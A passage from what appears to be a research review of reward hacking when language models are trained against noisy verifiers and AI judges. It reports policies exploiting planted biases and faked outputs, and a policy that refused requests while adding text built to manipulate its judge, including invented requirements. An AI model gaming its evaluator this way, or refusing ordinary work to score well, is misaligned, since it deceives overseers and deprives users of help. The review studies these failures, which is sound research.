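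The good results with Qwen also call for caution. Shao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that Qwen2.5-Math models can improve a lot on maths even when the rewards are random, while Llama and OLMo models don't. They argue that GRPO amplifies habits the model already has, such as laying out a solution like a Python program, which in these models happens to go with right answers. Leaked test questions may be another factor. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. So a Qwen model that improves at maths under noisy rewards may not have learned from the correct part of the reward. Still, the 72.02% can't be entirely spurious, because the same model failed to learn when the flip rate reached 50%.

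In a test outside maths, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on the 374 training problems of MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks with three unit tests each, and evaluated it with correct tests on 90 others. Clean training raised its score from 48.7 to 89.0 out of 100. Flipping the rewards for whole groups lowered the final score by less than one point at rates up to 20%, two points at 30%, and substantially more from 40% upwards. With only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting, the uncertainty is larger than most of these losses. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Some of the learning also didn't depend on the tests. The researchers never flipped the penalty for an answer without a code block, so the policy could learn to finish its code however noisy the rest of the reward was.

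Lv and colleagues had flipped the rewards for all answers to a question together, because they expected flips of single answers to slow training without much lasting effect. Plesner and colleagues found single-answer flips more harmful. With 10% noise, Qwen3 8B's best score was 89.1 when they flipped all answers to a question together and 86.4 when they flipped single answers, compared with 90.0 without noise. A second model, GLM4 9B, showed the same order, although most of these settings had only one or two runs.

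GRPO's normalisation is a likely reason that flipping individual rewards does more harm than flipping a whole group's. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong. Flipping every reward leaves them equal, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Flipping just one gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38, so the update strongly favours an arbitrary wrong answer. A judge that makes independent mistakes on each answer is closer to individual flips than to the whole-group flips that produced the most reassuring results.

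### Errors that repeat

Random flips may be a poor model of real errors. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argue that practical verifiers are usually deterministic, so they repeat the same mistake whenever the same answer comes up. In their experiments, they replaced entries in the answer key with the model's own wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered scores across five maths benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of it was meant to be wrong. About a sixth of the supposedly wrong answers turned out to be right. These errors repeat on each question but have no obvious feature in common, so the policy can't easily learn a general habit from them.

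Lv and colleagues also tested a reward that ignored correctness and depended only on phrasing. They collected 40 phrases that a successfully trained policy often used, such as "we know that", and added 0.025 to the reward for each one in an answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 70.21%, almost as high as with correct rewards, then declined as the policy began to revisit its reasoning repeatedly from new angles. This avoided a penalty for repetition, but the answers grew so long that they hit the length limit before giving a result. In some cases the policy had already found the right answer and kept going.

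At first, the phrases accompanied careful reasoning, and rewarding them helped. Later, the policy learned to produce them in ways that did not help. Anyone who stopped this run at its peak would have concluded that the reward worked nearly as well as checking the answers.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors on the same task. The task was adding and subtracting decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can generate as many of these problems as needed and check the answers exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four answers to each. Since no problem was repeated, the policies could only learn general habits rather than memorise the verifier's mistakes on particular problems.

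The researchers sort the outcomes into delays, plateaus and collapses by comparing the true reward with that of a run without the planted error. In a delay, the true reward lags behind but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it rises but stops well below that level. In a collapse, it eventually falls, often to almost zero. The table gives the percentage of 500 new problems that the policies solved in one attempt.

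| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that contain a displayed formula | 85.2 | 93.0 |
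| Rejects right answers that contain no displayed formula | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues classify random errors and systematic false negatives as errors that only delay learning. This fits the Qwen results, since every run with these errors ended within four points of the clean run. It fits OLMo less well, because OLMo finished 13.5 points behind when half of its correct answers were rejected at random, and it is unknown whether it would have caught up with more training.

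Models kept learning even when the verifier rejected nearly every right answer. In one test, the verifier gave no reward for any answer in English. The Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese and improved at arithmetic. OLMo kept replying in English but inserted repetitive words that kept the language detector from identifying its answers as English, so they could still earn reward.

Systematic false positives did far more damage. When the verifier accepted near misses, almost every answer earned full reward by about step 50. Rewards within a group were then nearly equal, so the policy had nothing left to learn from. It kept the arithmetic ability it had, because learning to give approximately correct answers is a step towards giving correct ones.

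The same rule had very different effects with the two words. With "Certainly", the policy opened its answers with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly, but it stopped improving because wrong sums received the same reward as right ones. With "python", it began to write something like a program, followed by an output block with an invented result. The reward had reinforced a whole way of answering that goes with the word and was useless for the task.

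These patterns held across three random seeds and under two other variants of the training algorithm. They also held for OLMo3-32B, which is more than four times as large as OLMo3-7B, although its runs lasted only 250 steps.

### Why the overall error rate predicts so little

A verifier can become more accurate but do more harm. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepts near misses and removed half of the accepted range, so that it accepted near misses only above the true value or only below it. The verifier made strictly fewer mistakes, but both policies ended up worse, especially OLMo. A one-sided range probably teaches the policy to overestimate or underestimate, whereas a range on both sides of the true value at least keeps it centred on the right answer.

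To find out what does predict the damage, they ran a larger experiment with three-word phrases as triggers. They sampled 9,216 answers from the untrained OLMo model and looked for phrases in 5 to 15% of them. For each phrase they computed the conditional advantage, which is positive if the phrase tends to appear in better-than-average answers. They then trained one policy for each of 51 phrases, with a verifier that accepted every answer containing that phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern.

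| Trigger phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Used the phrase in mostly correct working |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Used the phrase at each addition |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Dropped the phrase and learned arithmetic |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeated the instructions without answering |

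Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were common or fairly rare at the start. The correct part of the reward was already making them more frequent, so the policy soon used them all the time, and after that the reward no longer penalized the policy's mistakes. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were initially common and usually had no effect if they were rare.

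The overall error rate would not have distinguished these cases. The triggers "To the result" and "reason step by" give the verifier a similar error rate at the start of training, but one policy ended with a true reward of 0.68 and the other with 0.02. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random, a far higher error rate, left the same model at 87.4%. The trigger's conditional advantage indicates which way the errors will push the policy, and its frequency indicates in how many groups they will do so.

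It's less clear why rare phrases with a negative value disappear. An answer with "let me verify" always earned full reward, so each group that contained one should have made the phrase more likely. Presumably the policy sampled it too rarely, and by the time it could have spread, correct arithmetic earned the same reward. The experiment covers a narrow range of frequencies, so it doesn't establish a threshold below which a trigger is safe.

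### A trigger that fires half the time

The planted triggers described so far worked every time. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" run with a verifier that accepted triggering answers only some of the time. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's true reward fell at first, as before, but began to recover after about step 100. When the trigger worked only 50% of the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training was almost as fast as with a perfect verifier.

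Comparing average rewards explains more of this than Gupta and Joshi's account, which attributes it to a conditional advantage that is too low. That quantity uses true rewards, so it doesn't change with how often the verifier makes its mistake. An invented "python" result earns 1 if the trigger always works, and correct arithmetic can't earn more than that. If the trigger works half the time, the invented result earns 0.5 on average, while a policy that has learned to add can earn around 0.9. Timing must matter as well, because a policy early in training that gets only a fifth of its sums right would still earn more by using the trigger.

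This is compatible with the earlier calculation, in which a feature that received a bonus half the time still spread from 1% of answers to 60%. That feature had no downside, so any bonus was enough to favor it, whereas writing fake programs makes the policy lose right answers. Inconsistency in a judge therefore gives some protection against habits that ruin an answer, but much less against harmless-looking ones such as a line of self-praise.

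### Planted biases in a rubric judge

Wang and colleagues brought the method to rubric rewards with a training environment called CHERRL. Its reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{unbiased}}+\alpha\,b$$

where $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the score between 0 and 1 that an ordinary judge gives with the rubric. A second judge looks only for the planted feature and sets $b$ to 1 if it finds it and to 0 otherwise. The bonus $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. With that bonus, an answer worth 0.4 that praises itself gets 0.9 and beats a plain answer worth 0.8. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges, and the policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO.

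Each of the eight runs had one of four biases planted in its reward. Each bias was tried on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction-following tasks) and HealthBench (medical conversations). The lexical bias favoured particular wording, such as "empower" in one dataset and a closing "feel free" in the other. The tone bias favoured warm or reassuring closings, the self-praise bias favoured claims that the answer was good, and the format bias favoured a fixed three-part structure. In six runs the policy learned to exploit the bias, and the clean score levelled off or fell while the reward used in training kept rising.

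| Dataset | Planted bias | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Format | none seen | – | – |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
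| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | none seen | – | – |

Wang and colleagues counted hacking as having started once the reward used in training led the clean reward by about 0.1 and the feature appeared in at least 15 to 30% of the top-scoring answers. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and took the most common result. With a bonus of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 means that a fifth of all answers already have the feature, so the habit has been spreading for some time before the recorded step. The choice of thresholds made little difference in most runs, but for the format bias the recorded step ranged from 301 to 443.

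The last column gives HealthBench scores for the policies trained on HealthBench and, for the others, scores on IFBench, a separate test of instruction following. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 and the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3. Whenever the policy exploited a planted bias, it scored lower than the policy trained without one. Self-praise appeared last on both datasets but lowered scores the most, to well below where they had started, so how soon a policy starts exploiting a bias is a poor guide to how much the bias will lower its scores.

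Most of this did not show up on Arena-Hard, a more general benchmark in which a language model compares answers. The policy that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, higher than the cleanly trained policy's 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's own judge favored the learned habits.

Because the clean score comes from a judge, two of the authors checked it by grading answers from 24 randomly chosen steps with the same rubrics. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, which is close enough for the clean score to detect the larger falls in quality. The judge's accuracy does not affect the gap between the two rewards, because the gap contains only the planted bonus.

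### Discoverability and exploitability

Wang and colleagues distinguish how soon a policy finds a bias (discoverability) from how quickly the behavior that exploits it then spreads (exploitability).

Discoverability, they argue, depends on whether the feature goes together with good answers early in training. They measure this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any hacking:

$$\text{OR}=\frac{g\,(1-h)}{h\,(1-g)}$$

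Here $g$ is the share of good answers that have the feature and $h$ is the share of poor answers that have it, where a good answer is one with a clean score above 0.5. A value of 1 means that good and poor answers have the feature equally often. For self-praise on VerInstruct the value is 0.53, so if 10% of poor answers contained self-praise, about 5.6% of good ones would. The measure is similar to conditional advantage. When it is below 1, the clean part of the reward discourages the feature.

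Within each dataset, the biases with higher odds ratios appeared earlier. But each dataset had only three runs, and follow-up runs weaken the evidence. These repeated the lexical bias on HealthBench and the format bias on VerInstruct, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. In both repeats the lexical bias had the lower odds ratio (0.79 against 0.88, and 0.87 against 0.95), yet it appeared about 180 to 190 steps earlier. The two biases were tested on different datasets, so other differences between the datasets may explain this result. The contrast between self-praise and the other biases looks reliable, but small differences between odds ratios near 1 are probably poor predictors of which bias appears first.

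An odds ratio also doesn't measure how common the feature is. The authors think two of the runs showed no hacking because the features are rare, since a model seldom adds a blessing to an instruction-following task or organizes medical advice into three fixed parts. They expect that longer training would have revealed these biases too, but did not test this.

They argue that exploitability depends on how easily the policy can produce the feature. They prompted Qwen3-4B directly for each feature 300 times. It produced the lexical feature every time, the tone in 98.7% of attempts and self-praise in 95%, but the required format in only 66%. In every training run except the one with the format bias, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after hacking began.

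The easy feature, a lexical habit, spread faster with a larger bonus. It took 139 steps to reach a fifth of answers with a bonus of 0.3, 93 steps with 0.5 and 80 steps with 1.0. This effect is weaker than the previous section's rough estimate that tripling the bonus should cut the time to a third. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain some of the difference, because a larger bonus also spreads the rewards further apart. Once the habit had reached a fifth of answers, it took another 18 to 29 steps to reach three fifths.

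For the format bias, tripling the bonus made almost no difference. The feature reached 20% of high-scoring or ordinary answers at about step 170 and 30% at about step 311 with all three bonuses. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy's ability limited the spread. Another reading is that the bonus did not drive the early spread, and that the clean judge may have been favouring structured answers anyway.

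### Which biases carry over

A planted error can affect training only if the policy produces the feature that triggers it. Egashira and colleagues repeated their word-trigger experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, and it never wrote "python". Training went as if the verifier had no fault, although the same fault had destroyed the other two policies. Whether a judge's bias does harm therefore depends on the policy, and a judge that was safe with one model may not be safe with the next.

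The feature must also keep increasing the reward after the policy has learned to answer well. This may explain why the two studies found different results for features associated with poor answers. In the arithmetic runs, a right answer already received the maximum reward, so a policy that had learned to add could not increase its reward by writing "let me verify". In CHERRL, the bonus was added to the clean judge's score, so the policy could always gain another 0.5 by praising its answers, however good they were, and it eventually did. Judge scores that are still below their maximum resemble CHERRL in this respect.

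Run length may matter just as much. The phrase experiments stopped after at most 300 steps, but both self-praise habits in CHERRL appeared after step 450, so a 300-step test would have missed the bias that later did the most harm.

A policy can adopt a bias without losing answer quality, though. When Egashira and colleagues used the correct verifier on every tenth step, performance improved late instead of plateauing. Preventing the "python" collapse required the correct verifier on every second step. In most cases, however, the policies kept the trigger and combined it with correct working, which satisfied both verifiers. Where the rewarded feature is compatible with a good answer, occasional accurate grading protects quality without removing the bias.

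The numbers from these experiments are hard to transfer to real judges. A planted bonus of 0.3 to 1.0 is very large on a scale from 0 to 1, and it applies on every prompt whenever the detector finds the feature. A real preference may be much smaller, and may depend on the subject or on whether the judge can check the facts. The researchers also knew which feature to count, but with an unmodified judge, the policy may settle on one that nobody is counting. CHERRL's clean score comes from the same model as its bias detector, so any preference already in that model counts as quality in both rewards.

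A real judge has many biases at once, and their combined effect may not be the sum of their separate effects. Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that accepted anything containing "Certainly" but rejected everything in English. When tested separately, the first fault had caused a plateau and the second had caused a delay. With both faults, Qwen's training was again only delayed, because the model switched to Chinese in response to the language rule and so stopped writing "Certainly". OLMo collapsed completely under the same verifier.

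## Experiments that check the policy with a stronger judge

Experiments with planted errors cover only faults researchers already know about. To check whether a policy is exploiting unknown faults in an ordinary judge, researchers periodically have a reference judge, usually a much larger model, grade the policy's answers, and compare its scores with the training judge's.

In many of these experiments, the reference judge also labels the data that the training judge learns from. The training judge is then an imperfect copy of the reference judge, and any disagreement between them counts as the training judge's error. But the training judge may also learn the reference judge's faults, and comparing the two can't reveal a fault they share.

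### A law for learned reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, introduced the design that later experiments followed. Its judges were reward models of an older kind, which read an answer and output only a single number. The reference judge had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each of the smaller models, using PPO without a KL penalty.

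The reference's score rose at first and later fell, and one formula fitted all the curves:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, and $R$ is the reference's score, set to zero for the starting model. The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects how much the policy gains per unit of distance, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly that gain shrinks as the policy moves further away. The score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero:

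$$R'(d)=\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

At this distance the bracket in the formula equals $\beta$, so the peak score is $\beta d^*$. The curve returns to zero at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out as the peak. Past that point the reference rates the policy below the model it started from. The table applies these formulas to two sets of illustrative coefficients.

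| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Distance at the peak | KL at the peak | Peak score | KL where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 20 | 0.90 | 148 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 10.3 | 106 | 1.55 | 786 |

Lowering $\beta$ by a quarter lets the policy move more than twice as far from its starting point before its score starts to fall, and raises the peak score by about 70%. Larger reward models had this kind of effect in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, who could hold $\alpha$ constant across all sizes while $\beta$ fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. More training data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

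KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps in these runs, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to steps. The law therefore also describes approximately how the reference's score changes over a run. Adding a KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve. It didn't raise the reference's score at any given $d$, so it worked much like ending the run sooner.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the smaller reward model was trained on, for which its scores no longer track quality. Random errors alone can't explain the fall, because if the smaller model's score were the reference's score plus normally distributed noise, the reference's score would keep rising with it, only more slowly. They also warn that their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and that the law may not hold for policies that can.

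### No such law for judges that write their verdicts

Nobody has yet established a comparable law for generative judges, which write out their verdicts. Three later studies each cover part of the ground.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. GPT-4 provided the reference scores by comparing the policy's answers with human-written ones. The formula had half the error of a quadratic alternative, which shows that it can describe scores from a language model. But these methods don't use a judge during training, so the fit can't show how the coefficients change with the judge's size.

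Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of preference data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving further from the starting model brings no more real improvement, because the data isn't enough to identify any better answers. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ but raises the possible gain by only about 41%. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the experiments, but these used reward models that output a number and had at most 4 billion parameters.

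*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) comes closest to a scaling law for generative judges. The researchers trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using judges of 0.6 to 14 billion, all from the Qwen3 family. A 32-billion-parameter reference judge then compared the stories, and they converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess. For judges that gave a verdict without reasoning, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points, enough to win about 69% of comparisons, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of 176 points.

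This fit explained 95% of the variation, but it used six coefficients to describe only 16 combinations of judge and policy, with one run each. It describes how high a policy's rating gets rather than where the rating starts to fall. The researchers also fitted curves against KL divergence, but they don't count these as evidence because they could no longer fully reconstruct how they had processed the KL records. They call their formulas descriptive and don't offer them as predictions.

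### Larger judges delay the decline

Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed two-judge experiment with generative judges. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used these scores to fine-tune Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters as training judges. They used each training judge to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the reference judge graded the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

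The first set of judges gave scores without reasoning first. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from these judges, but every policy's score from the reference judge had fallen badly by the end of training. Larger judges delayed this decline and generally led to a higher peak in the reference score, as Gao and colleagues had found with reward models, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the decline.

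Liu and colleagues tried two remedies with their largest judge. A KL penalty made no real difference at any of four strengths between 0.001 and 0.1. A strong enough penalty should have held the policy back, so these were probably too weak to counter the judge's errors, or the runs were long enough to overcome them. They also had the reference write a rubric for each prompt and gave it to the judge. This raised the judge's agreement with the reference slightly, from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but the policy still exploited the judge.

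For maths problems, researchers can check the policy against the correct answers instead of a reference judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) did this with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The judge was given the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and the reward was the judge's confidence that the solution was right. The table shows results for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy that solved 33% of new problems before training.

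| Training judge | Answers accepted at the start | Answers accepted at step 150 | Answers correct at step 150 | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% | 100% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% | 91% | 25% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% | 58% | 33% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 60% | 91% | 11% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 60% | 88% | 30% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 62% | 100% | 2% | 99% |
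| OLMo 2, 7B | 59% | 94% | 21% | 89% |

Within each family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers and the policy kept more of its ability. Size is a poor predictor across families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters accepted between 47% and 89% of wrong answers by the end of training. The policy improved little with any judge, but it barely improved in 150 steps even when Wang rewarded it for correct answers. Its flat result with the Qwen 7B judge is therefore not a sign of harm, although its loss of ability with the weaker judges is.

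The wrong answers that the strongest judge accepted in this experiment didn't look like tricks. One was a fluent solution in which the policy's only mistake was to give the final sum, 5 + 8 + 28, as 31.

### Does the policy's size matter too?

A judge's size might matter only relative to the policy's. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) argue that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. At Google DeepMind, they trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The policy soon became better at maths than the judge. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. This happened faster with an even weaker judge.

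These results fit the idea that the gap between judge and policy matters most, but they don't establish it, because weakening the judge while keeping the same policy changes both the judge's ability and the gap. Wang separated the two by comparing pairs of runs. In one pair, a 3-billion-parameter judge graded the 0.5B policy and a 7-billion-parameter judge graded a 1.5B policy. The first judge had 6.3 times as many parameters as its policy and the second had 4.9 times as many, so if the gap mattered most, the first policy should have taken at least as long to fool its judge. By Wang's measure, it took roughly 26 steps, while the second took 90. Another pair showed the same pattern. The judge's ability therefore seems to matter more than the gap, although Wang's twelve combinations of judge and policy are too few to separate the two effects statistically. Only one combination had a judge smaller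 than the policy, and that judge was about as good at the problems as the policy was.

The evidence on larger policies is also mixed. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between the two reward models' scores. Raychev and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before its verdict, and found that larger policies peaked after fewer steps. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best rating at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when the records end, at about step 460. The largest policy also had the highest peak, so a developer who can tell when to stop would still prefer it. The two findings may be compatible, since a larger policy could reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps.

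### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu and colleagues' second set of judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. The researchers first trained these judges to imitate the reference's reasoning (distillation), then used GRPO to reward scores close to the reference's. The GRPO stage mainly fixed formatting faults, such as verdicts that never ended, which fell from 5–10% of outputs to under 1%.

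With judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters trained this way, the reference's scores for the policies rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster, approaching the top of the scale for some policies. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters was too small to prevent a decline, but its policies' scores fell less than those of policies trained with a judge of the same size that didn't reason.

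The table shows how closely each judge agrees with the reference on a fixed set of 738 answers. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. A judge that matched the reference on every answer would score 100.

| Training judge | Agreement | What the reference's scores showed |
|---|---|---|
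| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then severe decline |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rise, then severe decline |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | Late, steep rise |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, about 982 tokens | 89.3 | Late, steep rise |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Some strong policies, but weaker on average |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | Clear signs of hacking |
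| 4B, reasoning learned without distillation | 85.1 | Decline |
| 8B, reasoning learned without distillation | 86.0 | Decline |

Agreement on fixed answers did not predict these outcomes. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the reference more closely than the 4-billion-parameter judge with distilled reasoning (87.8 against 85.9), yet policies trained with the larger judge declined, while those trained with the smaller one earned very high scores. Two of the 8-billion-parameter judges had identical agreement, 86.0, but only the one that had learned from the reference's reasoning produced any strong policies. The fixed answers came from ordinary language models that had not been optimised against a judge, so the test contained few answers of the kind on which these judges later differed.

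Policies scored higher under the reference when their judges reasoned at greater length. To vary the length, the researchers set the reference to low, medium or high effort and trained a judge on its reasoning at each setting. The high-effort judge wrote about 23 times as many tokens per verdict as the low-effort judge, and its policies scored highest. However, length was not the only difference between the judges, because the high-effort judge also learned from the reference at the same setting that was later used to grade the policies.

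Distillation seems to have been essential. At 4 billion parameters, judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone had nearly the same agreement as distilled judges, but policies trained with them declined as they did with judges that didn't reason. A Qwen3-4B judge that reasoned without fine-tuning did little to improve the policies, although it soon gave them higher scores.

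The researchers also tried judges that compare two answers. Reasoning raised these judges' accuracy against the reference's choices from 90.0% to 94.8%, and the results for the policy followed the same pattern. Comparisons make training much slower, so the researchers tested this with only one policy, Llama-3.1-8B.

### Why the high scores were not quality

Liu and colleagues read about a hundred answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge and found that it had stopped helping users. It consistently declined the request and surrounded the refusal with text aimed at the judge, which made refusing look like the correct response. The reference gave such answers very high scores, so the results above do not show that a small judge that reasons can safely replace a much larger one.

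The researchers had seen similar behaviour in early tests, so they had already instructed the judges to give very low marks to answers written to manipulate the judge. They also rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to target this specific pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The same policy did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that was not used in its training. GPT-4.1 judges the benchmark by comparing a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. On the creative-writing prompts, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and behind only OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% among the listed models. On a set of harder prompts, mostly software and maths, it scored 39.1%. A policy trained with the comparing judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. It too relied on text aimed at the judge, including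 invented requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's real requirements and marked the opponent down for not meeting them.

The additive model of a judge's score explains how both judges can be wrong together. Leaving out random noise, split each judge's bias into a part that both judges share and a part of its own:

$$s_{\text{train}}=q+b_{\text{shared}}+b_{\text{train}},\qquad s_{\text{ref}}=q+b_{\text{shared}}+b_{\text{ref}}$$

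The difference between the two judges' scores is $b_{\text{train}}-b_{\text{ref}}$. True quality $q$ cancels out, as it should, but so does any bias the judges share. Suppose the quality of a policy's answers falls from 0.6 to 0.1 while the amount a shared bias adds to both scores grows from 0 to 0.8. Both scores then rise from 0.6 to 0.9, and the experiment appears to show that the policy improved.

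It isn't clear why only the reasoning judges led to this result. Imitating the reference's reasoning may also have taught the judges the reference's particular weaknesses, so that whatever fooled them fooled the reference too. The failure of the judges trained without distillation supports this explanation. Alternatively, simple tricks may not work on judges with good reasoning, so the policy can earn the highest scores only by finding a trick that works on strong judges in general. The late, sudden rise and the success against GPT-4.1, which wasn't used to train either judge, fit this explanation better. Both could be true. Either way, the steep rise after step 700 largely measured how well the policy had learned to deceive the reference, at least for the Llama policy. The two Qwen policies did not reach similar scores on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues suggest is due to differences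 between the starting models.

### The opposite result in story writing

Raychev and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about reasoning. They trained their reference on about 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes to show which story was more popular. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. It then labelled more pairs, which they used to train smaller judges either to answer directly or to reason first. During its training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and an algorithm called online DPO made the preferred story more likely relative to the other.

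At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than the judges that answered directly. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak rating. Its average lead across all eight was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67%. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their rating after the peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with direct judges. In one case, the training judge's rating of the policy kept rising from step 320 to step 460, while the reference's rating fell by about 300 points.

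A more accurate judge could produce a worse policy, even when the judges compared were checkpoints from the same training run. A 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3% over 300 steps as it learned to reason, but the checkpoint from step 250, which was 79.2% accurate, trained a better policy than the final checkpoint did.

These results conflict less with Liu and colleagues' than they appear to. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges learned through reinforcement learning alone, because their reference judge answered directly and had no reasoning to imitate. Liu and colleagues' judges trained that way also led to a decline. In both studies, the highest-scoring policies were trained with judges that reached their verdicts in the same way as the reference. Distilled reasoning did best in Liu and colleagues' study, where the reference reasoned at length, and direct answers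 did best in Raychev and colleagues' study. Part of each result may therefore reflect how closely the training judge resembled the reference, a possibility that Raychev and colleagues raise about their own work.

A small follow-up strengthens this doubt. A different judge, with 235 billion parameters, compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, each taken at its best point. It preferred the story from the policy trained with direct answers in 42 pairs, barely more than half. High ratings also didn't guarantee varied writing. At its best-rated point, one of these policies began 94% of its stories with the same line.

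### Faults that many judges share

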